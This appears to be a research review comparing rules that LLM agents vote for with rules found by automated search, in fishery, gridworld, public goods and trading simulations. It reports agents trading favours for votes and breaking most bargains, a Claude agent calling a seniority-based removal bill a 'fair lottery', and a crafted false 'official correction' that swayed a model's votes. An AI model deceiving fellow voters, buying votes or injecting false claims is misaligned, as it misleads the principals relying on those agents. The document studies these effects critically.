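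Rehm's agents then vote yes or no on each proposed law, and a majority enacts it, as in the experiment by Niranjani and colleagues. Three of Rehm's five agents can therefore bind or expel the other two. Hota and Jokinen's agents instead each vote for exactly one of the competing proposals. In groups of ten different models, 30 of 120 rounds ended without a winner.

A bare majority is especially dangerous when membership is up for a vote. In a simulation described in *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024), two factions could change the rule about who counts as a citizen and then eliminate each other. When the factions were equal in size, each won about half the time. When one led by 51 to 49, it won 90% of the time. Raising the quorum from 60% to 66% cut the minority's share of wins from 10% to 5%. Pitt and Mertzani conclude that citizenship should be kept separate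 from ordinary disputes over resources.

The designer also decides what the voters see. In the fishery, if a law breaks the simulation's constraints during its trial run, its author sees the error and has two chances to fix it. The ballot then shows the law's name, its author, a one-sentence summary and a list of its immediate effects, but not its code. If the law has no immediate effects, the ballot omits this list, so a law that would expel someone in a future crisis looks much like one that wouldn't.

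The environment enforces Rehm's adopted laws, but Hota and Jokinen's rules are text that has no effect after the round ends. Their experiment can therefore show how agents argue and vote, but not whether the rules work.

Finally, the group needs a way to remove a bad rule. Rehm's agents can repeal or amend any of their laws by name, but they can't amend the voting rule, because the software gives their laws no access to it. Pitt and Mertzani favour this kind of limit. They borrow it from Nomic, a game by the philosopher Peter Suber in which players move by changing the rules. Nomic protects some of its rules from being changed easily. If the procedure for enacting and repealing laws is protected in this way, a would-be autocrat can't simply rewrite it.

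### A fishery under its own laws

GovSim-SelfGovern is the fullest test so far of agents that live under their own laws. Five agents share a lake for up to twelve rounds. If the lake holds S fish, the agents catch H of them and the lake can support at most C in the next round, then the next round starts with

the smaller of C and 2 × (S − H)

fish. A full lake of 100 can therefore give up 50 fish every round and recover. Each agent needs 7 fish per round, or 35 for the group. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings, and it starves if they run out.

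Rehm varied how many fish the lake could support. Eight language models from four companies each played five runs of every version, for 40 runs per version. One model played all five agents in each run, so the voters were always copies of one another. The agents could still talk in the runs without laws. The table gives the share of runs that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving.

| Condition | Lake's capacity | Catch it can sustain | The group's needs | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
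|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, legislation seems to have helped. Each run with laws was paired with a matching run without them. In 15 of the 40 pairs only one run survived, and in 12 of those 15 it was the run with laws. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would look impressive by luck. Correcting for this raises the p-value to .211, which is weak evidence.

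The effect of laws also varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished the lake in every run without laws and survived four of five runs with them. GPT-5.4 Mini survived every run with or without laws. Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws, surviving one run instead of three. With only five runs for each model, none of these differences is certain, but they suggest that laws help most when a model would otherwise overfish and can write a sensible limit.

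Under fatal scarcity, a catch limit can't solve the problem because the lake can feed exactly four agents (4 × 7 = 28), but not five. The group can either save fish while the lake is still shrinking or reduce its own size. Rehm counts a run as a success if members leave by law and nobody starves, so a law that removed one agent early enough could have led to a success.

Across all three conditions, the agents put 2,171 working laws to a vote and passed 531. Catch limits made up 46.6% of the proposals and passed 35.4% of the time. Welfare measures made up 29.5% and passed 23.4% of the time. The third most common kind, laws whose preview named a member they would remove, made up 16.9%. These laws might have saved the agents, but only 6 of the 366 (1.6%) passed.

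Part of the reason is that, under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 bills that named someone would have removed at least two agents at once. A full lake would have required fewer removals, though the agents may already have overfished it by then. Agents voted for bills that would remove them 6% of the time and for bills that would spare them only 18% of the time, so self-interest can't be the whole explanation.

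Being named in the preview was clearly part of why some authors didn't vote for their own bills. Almost all the removal laws (98.3%) named nobody in their code and selected members by a general test, such as their position in a list, so an author might not know whom its law would remove until it saw the preview. In the fatal-scarcity runs without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own bills 66.1% of the time when the preview named only others, and 18.9% of the time when it named the author.

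Only one of the 91 larger bills passed. Its author, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described it in the code as a fair lottery, but the code ranked members by how long they had been active. The bill passed by three votes to two and removed four of the five agents, including its author. All three agents that voted for it were among those removed. That run accounts for the entire 2.5% in the table, and the community that survived fatal scarcity consisted of one agent.

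### More thought, one ruler or a full treasury

Rehm tried three changes to the fatal-scarcity game to find out why the agents usually failed. The first allowed the models to reason at length before proposing and voting. Survival rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, or 11 runs in 40, and the agents removed members in all 11 of those runs. They passed 62.0% of all proposals, up from 23.6%, and 47 of 156 removal laws, up from 5 of 147. Extended reasoning made at least some models more willing to remove members. GPT-5.4 Nano, which had proposed no removals without it, proposed 39 and passed 29.

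The second change gave one agent the power to enact any valid law without a vote. Every removal law now took effect, but survival reached only 15.0%, and the difference from majority rule could easily be due to chance (p = .062). This suggests that voters' reluctance wasn't the only obstacle, since the dictator still had to propose the right law in time. All six successes came from two models, Qwen 3.5 122B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The dictators also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than the majorities had (3.27 against 3.73), while the groups with extended reasoning enacted 10.62. Rehm didn't test a dictator with extended reasoning. Doing so would help to separate the effect of concentrated power from that of careful thought.

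The third change put 100 units into a common treasury at the start. Once the lake has shrunk, the group needs 7 more fish per round than it can sustainably catch, a total of at most 84 over twelve rounds. The treasury could cover that whole gap, but the agents had to pass a law to distribute it. Survival again rose to 27.5%, but this time ten of the eleven successful runs kept all five members. Proposals to remove a member fell from 147 to 49.

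Extended reasoning and the treasury produced the same survival rate but very different societies. An operator who looked only at that rate would have no reason to prefer one to the other, but most principals would, particularly if their own agent was among those expelled.

Timing probably mattered too. All seven runs with a first removal in the first three rounds survived, compared with one of the six where it came in round seven or later. These are very few runs, and groups that legislate early may also be better at everything else. But delay also leaves fewer fish to save.

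### How the ballot changes the vote

A few removal laws contained a condition that hadn't yet come true, so their previews showed nobody leaving. These laws passed 7.1% of the time, more often than other removal laws. To find out why, Rehm took one from an actual run and had the same eight models vote on it in a controlled test. When the number of fish fell to a certain level, the law cut catches to the minimum and removed any agent that couldn't meet its needs. Rehm varied that level. When it was just above the current stock, the law removed an agent at once, and the ballot named that agent. When it was 10 fish, the law had no immediate effect, and the ballot listed none.

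The models approved the immediate removal 8.3% of the time and the deferred one 54.7%. Two thirds of those that voted on the deferred law from a summary mentioned the removal when giving their reasons, so they hadn't overlooked what the law could do.

Rehm describes this as the same removal in two forms, but one law will certainly expel a member today, while the other will do so only in a crisis that may never come. A sensible voter could support an emergency power and oppose using it now. In the main runs, a removal followed 28 of the 31 enacted removal laws whose previews named someone, but only 24 of the 66 whose previews named nobody.

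A follow-up experiment separated the effect of when an agent would be removed from the effect of naming that agent. When the removal was immediate but the agent was unnamed, the ballot stated only that one agent would be removed.

| Removal takes effect | Approval, victim unnamed | Approval, victim named |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| In a future crisis | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing had a larger effect than naming, but the effect of naming is harder to justify because the law stays the same and only the ballot changes. Naming the threatened agent lowered approval of the deferred law from 53.8% to 15.3% when that agent was the voter, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when it was another agent. The unnamed ballot already included figures from which a careful reader could work out who was at risk, but the agents mostly failed to notice the danger to themselves unless the ballot named them.

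Replacing the summary with the law's source code had an even larger effect. Approval of the deferred removal fell from 74.3% to 35.4%. Approval of a harmless version of the law, which raised the weak agent's catch limit instead of removing the agent, also fell, from 80.8% to 45.2%, so the drop didn't come from the code revealing a hidden harm. The models seem to be warier of code than of a sentence describing it. Under majority rule, that difference would decide many votes.

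Rehm also tested how far a short note at the start of the prompt could move the vote. This time the law simply removed one agent, named on every ballot. Under fatal scarcity and with no note, the models accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Each note is several sentences long, though Rehm's abstract attributes the swing to a single sentence. The communal note also promises that sacrifice will be rewarded through the community's survival, so it changes more than the tone.

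Other notes gave facts or rules. Approval for removing another agent fell from 50.0% to 39.6% when a note stated that a removed agent would not survive long, and to 22.5% when a note stated that removal required a documented offence, public evidence and a prior warning. Rehm finds it striking that procedure mattered more than harm. But the law on the ballot met none of the requirements in the second note, so voters who rejected it may have been following the rules they had just read.

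### Whether a vote shows what the agents want

These results make it hard to treat a vote as a report of settled preferences. Rehm concludes that there is "almost no stable disposition to discover", at least about sacrifice. Two kinds of evidence support this conclusion, and they deserve different weight.

The swing from 2.5% to 91% comes from what amount to instructions. The self-interest note reads, "Your primary obligation is to your own survival and prosperity." Developers train language models to follow the directions in their prompts, so an agent that votes to save itself is doing as it was trained. Its vote expresses the wishes of whoever wrote the prompt. If that person is the agent's principal, this may be what everyone wants, just as a shareholder wants a proxy to follow instructions. The vote's dependence on the prompt defeats only the claim that the rule reflects the agents' own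 will.

The effects of the ballot can't be excused in this way, because nobody told the agents to want something different when the ballot showed code instead of a summary. Whether a principal wanted the law to pass or fail, one of the two formats would have served that principal poorly. The person who designs the ballot therefore holds much of the power in such a system, and may not realise it. Human voters are also sensitive to wording and to the order of names on a ballot, but they usually have other sources of information and some time to talk to their neighbours.

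Anyone who can send the agents messages can also influence their votes. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a removal when there were plenty of fish. The most effective message was presented as an official correction and falsely stated that the lake was failing, that the victim had consented and that it would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40. People would probably change their votes too if they believed those claims, so the problem is that the agents had no way to check them.

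The votes still depended on the circumstances. With no note, the models' acceptance of their own removal rose from 4% when fish were plentiful to 8% under duress and 34% when the lake couldn't feed everyone. That is the right direction if removal is only worthwhile when it saves the others. When fish were plentiful, even the communal note changed little. The agents responded to reasons, but which reasons they noticed depended heavily on the presentation. Someone who wants to rely on such a vote could put the same law to the agents in several formats and treat the result as informative only if it stays the same across them.

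### Voting for oneself, for friends and for the incumbent

Rehm's agents mostly voted according to how a law would affect them. In Hota and Jokinen's NomicLaw, agents also had an incentive to get their own proposals passed, because a winning proposal earned its author 10 points. The study gave ten open-source models legal puzzles about AI, such as who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes. Over five rounds, each agent proposed a rule, defended it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own.

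In groups of five copies of the same model, some agents voted mainly for themselves, including Llama 2 (87% of the time) and Qwen 3 (74%). In mixed groups of ten different models, no model voted for itself more than 44% of the time. When another agent had supported them in the previous round, agents in same-model groups returned the vote 45% of the time, compared with 16% in mixed groups. Hota and Jokinen infer that mixing models discourages self-promotion and trading favours.

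The experiment can't quite establish that, because the mixed groups were also twice as large. An agent voting at random would choose itself 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% of the time in a group of ten, and it would also return favours more often in the smaller group. Chance alone doesn't explain a figure like 87%, but some of the apparent vanity may have been good strategy under the scoring rules. If all the agents voted for themselves, each received 5 points, so a group of five earned 25 points in total, compared with only 10 for agreeing on a rule.

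In the mixed groups, the problem was that a few models won most of the rounds. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of the 120 and Llama 2 won 16, while Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Hota and Jokinen didn't measure whether the winning rules were better. A principal whose agent runs on a less persuasive model could have an equal vote and still have nearly all its proposals fail.

Agents can also vote for a leader instead of a rule. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play a public goods game under a manager who could reward and punish the others. Every five rounds, the incumbent defended its record, the candidates made speeches and the group voted. The incumbent lost none of the 27 elections among copies of the same model and four of the 48 in groups that mixed models. In all four, the job passed between Grok and Claude.

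The agents split their votes among several challengers, and the incumbent won because the post goes to whoever gets the most votes, even without a majority. A run-off, or a yes-or-no vote on whether to keep the manager, might have produced more turnover. Incumbents may also have deserved to stay. In one set of mixed-group games with elections, the agents contributed something to the pool in 99% to 100% of cases, so voters had little to complain about. Giving the agents a bad manager would better test whether they can remove one.

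Paying the manager a salary led more models to offer favours for votes, which candidates could do through private messages to individual voters. When the job was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen made such offers. With a salary of 5 tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did too, and only GPT-4o did not. Of the bargains that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from promise to payment, both sides honoured only 18%, while voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%.

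## Searching for rules from outside by simulation

The alternative to a vote is to search for rules. This requires a simulation in which agents live under each candidate set of rules, a score for how well they do, and a source of new rules. Language models have made new rules much easier to produce. Random changes to a paragraph of English mostly yield nonsense, but a model can read a set of rules and its results and write a plausible revision.

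### How the search works

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes the search loop that Niranjani and colleagues later compared with voting.

1. The search starts from a candidate constitution. Theirs told agents to sabotage opponents, hoard resources and put their own survival first.
2. Six agents live under the constitution in a simulated world for 40 turns. The computer runs this simulation twice and averages the results, because language models don't behave identically every time.
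3. A language model receives the constitution, its score, and the agents' productivity and conflict rates. The prompt asks whether the rules are specific enough, whether their order of priority is right and whether agents are wasting turns. The model then writes a revised constitution.
4. The revision goes through the same simulation. If it does well enough to enter the archive, it can become the starting point for further revisions.

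The loop repeats up to 30 times. A full search takes about 180 simulations and costs $50 to $100.

A search that always revised the current best constitution would be simpler but could get stuck, because a constitution may be better than every slight variation on it and still be far worse than a quite different one. One of Kumar and colleagues' searches became permanently stuck on rules under which agents sent messages almost constantly.

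One protection against this is to keep several separate populations, called islands. Each of the three islands holds ten constitutions and develops mostly on its own, so an early success on one can't immediately crowd out different ideas on the others. Every five rounds, the search copies the best two constitutions from each island to the next.

The MAP-Elites method also preserves variety. It sorts candidates into boxes by their features and keeps the best one in each box. Kumar and colleagues use a grid of 64 boxes, arranged by number of rules and by score. A short constitution can therefore stay in the grid while longer ones score higher, and it may later prove to be a better starting point. The search usually picks high scorers to revise, but 10% of the time it picks at random.

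Three searches with a single island reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, while two searches with three islands reached 0.530 and 0.577. These five searches are weak evidence that more islands help. According to the published pseudocode, a search with three islands also tries three new constitutions per round instead of one, so the higher scores may come just from trying more constitutions.

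Testing each candidate only twice is also a problem, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. The winning constitution scored 0.577 during the search but averaged 0.556 over ten runs, two of which came from the search. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026), which uses a similar search to find protocols for groups of agents, averages 30 simulations per candidate. It also shows the model two candidates unrelated to the one it is revising, and sometimes prompts it for a fundamentally different strategy.

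### Two teams and an Overseer

Kumar and colleagues' agents live on a grid of 36 squares. One team of three needs 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the squares next to it. On each turn it can take one action, such as moving, gathering or depositing resources, sending a message, giving something away, trying to steal, or attacking another agent. An attack eliminates the victim 25% of the time.

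Every ten turns, a part of the program called the Overseer eliminates the agent that has deposited the least. An agent can therefore protect itself either by working harder or by hurting a rival. The program then calculates a stability score,

S = 0.5 × P + 0.3 × V − 0.2 × C,

and replaces any negative result with zero. P is productivity, the average completion of the two projects. V is the fraction of agents alive at the end. C measures conflict: each attack or theft adds 0.1, up to a maximum of 1.

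The search was compared with three baseline constitutions. One was the aggressive constitution it had started from. Another told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, following principles that Anthropic uses for its models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the third in a single attempt. Each constitution was tested in ten runs, with the model GPT-OSS-120B playing all the agents.

| Constitution | Score | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Social actions |
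|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.000 | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% |
| Found by the search | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% |

The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so survival was the same under the last three constitutions and the highest possible score was 0.6. Productivity accounts for the searched rules' entire lead over "helpful, harmless, honest", and for about 0.20 of their 0.22 lead over Claude's rules. Kumar and colleagues include survival in the score to protect the worst-off, but under any of these rules the Overseer eliminates the agent that has contributed least.

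The constitution found by search has seven rules in strict order of priority. The first requires agents to immediately deposit anything they are carrying that their team needs. Others direct agents towards the resource their team lacks most, allow broadcasts only about rich finds, and allow attacks only in response to an attack. An agent told to "be honest" spent its turn announcing where it had found the wood it was carrying instead of depositing it.

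Social actions, which include gifts as well as messages, fell by 98.6% compared with "helpful, harmless, honest". Kumar and colleagues think agents no longer needed to talk because shared, specific rules made them predictable. A simpler possible explanation is that a message used up a turn an agent could have spent working. Agents that can talk and work at the same time might gain nothing from talking less.

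The search history also suggests that silence wasn't the main improvement. Most of the productivity gain came between rounds 11 and 18, when the rules began sending agents towards their team's largest shortage. Over those rounds, productivity in the best constitution rose from 31% to 83%, while social actions fell only from 33% to 25%. The deposit rule arrived in round 23 and nearly ended communication, but productivity then rose only to 95%.

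The constitution Claude wrote isn't a fair measure of what a model can design without a search. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but the prompt they print describes a game with no explicit winner and doesn't include the stability score. The search received a score for every attempt. Giving Claude the formula and several attempts with feedback would show more clearly what the islands and the archive add.

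The productivity figures are also hard to reconcile with the description of the game. The projects need 300 units, and an agent supposedly gathers one unit per turn. With an elimination every ten turns, the agents have at most 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns in total, so 91% seems too high. Perhaps the program lets agents pick up several units at once. All four constitutions presumably ran in the same program, so their ranking may still be right, but the percentages don't reliably show how much work the agents did.

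### The score is a choice of values

Someone had to choose the weights of 0.5 for productivity, 0.3 for survival and 0.2 for conflict. Kumar and colleagues connect the terms with ideas from moral philosophy, such as total welfare, concern for the worst-off and the prevention of harm. Those ideas may explain why each term is included, but not why productivity should have two and a half times the weight of conflict.

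Suppose a designer who cares more about peace swaps those two weights, giving productivity 0.2 and conflict 0.5. Using the unrounded productivity figures, the scores become:

- Helpful, harmless, honest: 0.2 × 0.298 + 0.3 × 0.333 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.160
- Written by Claude: 0.2 × 0.508 + 0.3 × 0.333 − 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.157

The order of the two constitutions narrowly reverses. With weights of 0.1 for productivity and 0.6 for conflict, the gap widens, with scores of 0.130 and 0.097. The order reverses whenever conflict has more than about 2.33 times the weight of productivity. In the game, this means treating one attack or theft as worse than losing 23 percentage points of productivity. Kumar and colleagues' weights make it equal to losing 4 points. Running more simulations can't show which weighting is right.

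The searched constitution keeps its lead under any positive weights, because it has the highest productivity, no conflict and as much survival as the game allows. Kumar and colleagues checked 27 combinations of weights, and it beat "helpful, harmless, honest" in all of them. But changing the weights only tests the qualities already in the formula. The score doesn't measure how evenly agents share the work, for example, or whether each team has a survivor, which is part of Kumar and colleagues' own definition of success.

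The score also affects which rules the search finds. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, ran the same kind of automated search with two objectives. In the game Cleanup, ten agents collect apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Cleaning benefits everyone but puts the cleaner at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly revised the instructions and tools of a second model, which wrote a program to control all ten agents.

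When the objective was the group's total reward, the resulting programs gave some agents the permanent job of cleaning. When it was the reward of the worst-off agent, all four searches produced an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a rota. None of the four searches for total reward did. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, the results were:

| Objective | Group reward per step | Worst-off agent's total reward |
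|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 3.20 | −211 |
| Reward of the worst-off | 3.16 | 290 |

Fairness reduced the group's reward by about 1% here, but a search that counted only total reward did not select for it. The reduction was larger when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the programs, with group reward falling from 3.12 to 2.57. Gallego's agents all run one program and can't refuse their turn on the rota, so his results concern what a search will find and don't show whether self-interested agents would accept it. He describes a division of labour in which a human defines what to optimise and the AI decides how.

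A search that maximises cooperation may find ways to manipulate agents. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) had a language model propose campaigns to make 80 simulated agents cooperate. Unrestricted campaigns produced a cooperation rate of 0.873, compared with 0.770 when the system banned fear and exaggeration and penalised pressure. But when cooperation was multiplied by measures of autonomy, integrity and fairness, the unrestricted campaigns scored lower, at 0.645 against 0.741. De Curtò and de Zarzà chose the formula for autonomy, which falls automatically as agents' exposure to the campaigns rises. Their result is therefore more an illustration of how a score can hide something its designers care about than a measurement of how much autonomy a real population would lose.

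The same label can also mean different things in different settings. When Niranjani and colleagues reused the stability score, C still meant aggression in the gridworld, but in their public goods and trading games it meant free-riding within a team. By keeping C's weight at 0.2, they therefore made a new judgement about how bad free-riding is.

### A search for rules that people would vote for

Designers can avoid choosing the values themselves by using other people's votes as the score. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tried this at DeepMind in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, before language models could write constitutions. Their work was a forerunner of the searches above, although they were searching for a way to divide money among people.

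Groups of four people played a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. One player received 10 coins each round, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 depending on the group. The rule being designed determined how to divide the shared pool. Equal shares would encourage free-riding, while returning money in proportion to contributions would preserve the initial inequality. A rule that took too much from the richest player could make that player stop contributing.

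The researchers first trained neural networks on records of people playing the game, so that these virtual players would contribute as people did. They then needed a model of voting. In earlier trials, people's votes had depended mostly on how much a rule paid them relative to their endowment. If d is the difference between rules A and B in a player's total relative payout, the virtual player votes for A with probability

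1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d)).

A player whose payouts over the whole game are one full endowment higher under A than under B therefore votes for A about 80% of the time. Another network learned, by trial and error, a rule that won as many of these simulated votes as possible.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to use in the final rounds. The searched rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares and 60.8% against shares proportional to contributions. It won 54.5% against its closest rival, which paid players according to the fraction of their endowment they contributed. Where the initial inequality was greatest, it had no reliable lead over this rival, winning 47.4%.

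The searched rule also rewarded the fraction of an endowment that a player gave, so someone who contributed both their 2 coins counted as more generous than someone who contributed 5 out of 10. But it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their endowment. Koster and colleagues also paid 61 experienced players £2 for every vote they won by dividing the pool themselves. In a new election, 62.4% of players preferred the searched rule to these human referees.

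The simulated voters had to resemble the real ones. In another version, the researchers replaced the imitations of people with players that only maximised their own return. The resulting rule favoured the three poorer players so heavily that, when real people played under it, the richest soon stopped contributing and everyone suffered. People preferred the original rule, found with the imitations, by 57.2% to 42.8%. Designers of rules for AI agents have an advantage because they can run the simulation with the same model that will later follow the rules, though the agents' real environment may still differ from the simulated one.

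Koster and colleagues' project falls between self-made and optimised rules. People's choices guided the search, and the players' votes affected which rule they would use in the final rounds. But nobody bound by the rule could propose, amend or argue for one. Saetra and colleagues (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI" and regard the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning.

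Koster and colleagues warn that maximising votes can sacrifice a minority to a majority. They present the method as a way to develop policies, with elected humans still deciding whether to adopt them. In a later review, *Deep mechanism design* (2025), Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues add that researchers still have to choose whose votes to collect and how to combine them. Using votes as the score replaces the choice of weights with a choice of electorate and voting rule, which is at least a more familiar choice to defend.

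### Later searches

Koster and colleagues needed rival rules to train against, and the choice of rivals could influence the result. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a successor, HCMD-zero, that starts with a random rule instead. People play two games under it and vote for the one they prefer, and the system learns from their votes and produces a new rule for the next group. After about seven rounds, the rule was more popular than strong human-designed rules.

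Other work has returned to measures of economic success. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a system to allocate a shared resource to maximise the players' total return rather than their votes. *LLM Economist* (2025) searches for tax policies in a simulated society of language-model agents, with incomes and backgrounds drawn from US census statistics. Such searches can produce odd results. An earlier system, the AI Economist, searched for taxes that maximised productivity multiplied by equality. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, the resulting rates were above 50% at every income level and were highest, at up to 80%, for people with lower incomes.

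In 2026, researchers also began to use "constitution learning" for a narrower task, which *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines as deriving readable rules from a limited number of examples with known answers. The paper's main application is finding private information in documents. One agent marks passages using the current rules, a second analyses its mistakes, and others write or edit a rule in response. The system accepts a change if it improves performance on the same batch of documents, and at the end keeps the constitution that does best on a separate set.

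Thareja and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score that penalises both missed passages and false alarms. On legal documents, the learned rules scored 67.3 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for the best existing tagging program they tested. On medical documents, the scores were 26.7 and 12.0. Each test used only 16 documents. These rules guide an agent doing a task for which people have already labelled the right answers. No such labels exist for a group of agents whose interests conflict, such as those sharing a fishery.

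The results of a search may also include parts that contribute nothing. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used a search to design methods for solving games, then tested which components of the best ones were necessary. Much simpler versions did as well or better on new games. The paper recommends that people test and simplify the candidates a search produces. Kumar and colleagues varied the number of islands but not the individual rules, so some of their seven rules may contribute nothing. Removing one rule at a time and rerunning the simulation would help identify them.

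## Self-made and optimised rules compared: scores, and what happens when incentives change

In May 2026, Niranjani and colleagues published the first controlled comparison between rules that agents vote for and rules that a search finds. The optimised rules scored well above the voted ones in two of three games. When the experimenters changed one game so that cooperation made everyone poorer, the same optimised rules scored worst. Both measurements look sound, but the paper's explanations for them are weaker, and its own tables suggest a different explanation of what the agents were doing.

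### Three games and 180 runs

Every agent ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Six agents played at a time, in two teams of three, and the Overseer eliminated the worst performer every ten turns. One game was the gridworld from the earlier search, lengthened to 80 turns. Another was the public goods game, played for 40 rounds with a multiplier of 1.5. In the trading game, each agent had a private stock of goods such as grain and timber and a private list of what it needed, and could offer swaps to any other agent.

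Some groups had no rules, and some made their own by vote. The rest received a fixed set that Kumar and colleagues' search method had found for that game. Ten runs of each condition in each game make 90 runs, and a test of different multipliers added another 90. Averaging the stability scores of the individual runs gives:

| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Optimised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
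| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

In both the gridworld and the public goods game, the worst run under optimised rules scored higher than the best run under voted rules. Most of the gridworld gap came from productivity, as teams completed an average of 92% of their projects under optimised rules and 70% under voted rules. Less fighting accounted for a little under a quarter of the gap. Survival didn't contribute to it, because the Overseer had eliminated everyone by the end. In the gridworld, voted rules didn't score reliably higher than no rules (p = .182).

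In trading, all the differences could easily be due to chance. With ten runs per condition, a moderate effect is still possible, and the optimised rules' true lead over voted ones could plausibly be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.07. Niranjani and colleagues think there was no good general rule to find, because the right offer depends on what the other trader wants, and the model already reasons about that case by case. The trading rules found by the search are noticeably tentative, and one is that an agent should "consider rejecting" an unsuitable offer.

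### What the voters and the search wrote

The search produced three short rules for the public goods game. The top-priority rule is "Each round, contribute the maximum allowed amount: contribute(10)." Another requires agents to punish anyone who contributed less than 10 in the previous round, spending at most one token per round. The last requires them to announce every round that they will contribute fully.

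The highest-scoring voting group in that game also finished with three rules, but they were worded like legislation. Under one, "5% of the total communal wealth is collected into a redistribution pool" each round, and the money goes to the poorest quarter of players only if inequality passes a threshold. Another gives a grant to any player whose wealth falls below a fifth of the average. The third sets the minimum contribution at 1% of wealth, which the group had reduced from a higher figure.

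The game had no way to collect that 5% or pay those grants. Voters in the gridworld raised and lowered each other's "resource share", which the game doesn't have, and one group of traders decided to put repeat offenders on a "performance improvement plan". Niranjani and colleagues call the optimised rules behavioural directives and the voted ones governance policies. An agent can carry out a directive by choosing an action, but a policy of this kind needs an administrator, and these agents had none. Making such laws might have helped them more in Rehm's fishery, where the environment enforces the laws.

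### When cooperation stops paying

The second set of 90 runs used only the public goods game. The experimenters took the rules that the search had found for a multiplier of 1.5 and used them unchanged at 1.5, 1.0 and 0.75. At 1.0 the pool pays back what goes in. At 0.75 the group loses a quarter of every token contributed, so it does best if nobody contributes. Voting groups knew the multiplier and wrote new rules each time.

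The last two columns of this table are calculated for groups that never punish anyone.

| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Optimised rules | Everyone contributes everything | Nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.475 | 0.350 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 0.475 | 0.600 |

The optimised rules' score hardly moves because of how the paper measures productivity. It divides the players' total wealth by what six players would earn if all of them survived 40 rounds and contributed everything. If the multiplier is m, each would earn 10m tokens per round, so the benchmark is

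6 × 40 × 10m = 2,400m.

Because the Overseer removes a player every ten rounds, the group has only 180 turns instead of 240. If the players contribute everything, their total wealth is 1,800m. Productivity is then

1,800m / 2,400m = 0.75,

and the multiplier cancels. A third of the players survive, so the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.475 for any multiplier. If nobody contributes, each player simply keeps 10 tokens per turn. Productivity is 1,800 / 2,400m, or 0.75 / m, which rises as the multiplier falls.

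The score can therefore hold steady while players lose much of their wealth. Under the optimised rules, average wealth per player fell from 444 tokens at a multiplier of 1.5 to 226 at 0.75, while the score rose slightly. In voting groups, average wealth fell from 338 to 263, but the score rose from 0.380 to 0.536 because the benchmark fell faster than their wealth. The ranking at each multiplier is still meaningful, and at 0.75 the optimised rules left players with less than the 251 tokens they would have had with no rules.

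Niranjani and colleagues conclude that voted rules adapt to changing incentives and fixed optimised rules can't. But in the experiment, voters wrote new rules for each multiplier, while the search wasn't run again. A fairer test of the rules would impose the voted rules from the games with a multiplier of 1.5 on games with a multiplier of 0.75. Comparing the two methods fairly would mean rerunning the search at 0.75. A rule to contribute nothing would score about 0.60 there, which would give the search a strong signal.

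Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested repeated searches in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*. They gave three cooperators one constitution and three free-riders another, and had a search revise each in turn for up to 30 rounds. Both sides ended with scores near 0.78 at every multiplier tested (1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0). Contributing benefits the group at all four multipliers, so these runs don't cover the most important case, which is whether a search would learn to stop contributing when it no longer benefits the group.

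The change tested here wouldn't require a new search each time the multiplier changed. A single rule could require agents to contribute 10 tokens if the multiplier is above 1 and nothing if it is below. A search that tested each candidate rule at several multipliers would favour such a rule. This approach wouldn't help with changes that nobody thought to simulate, which are the harder problem for fixed rules.

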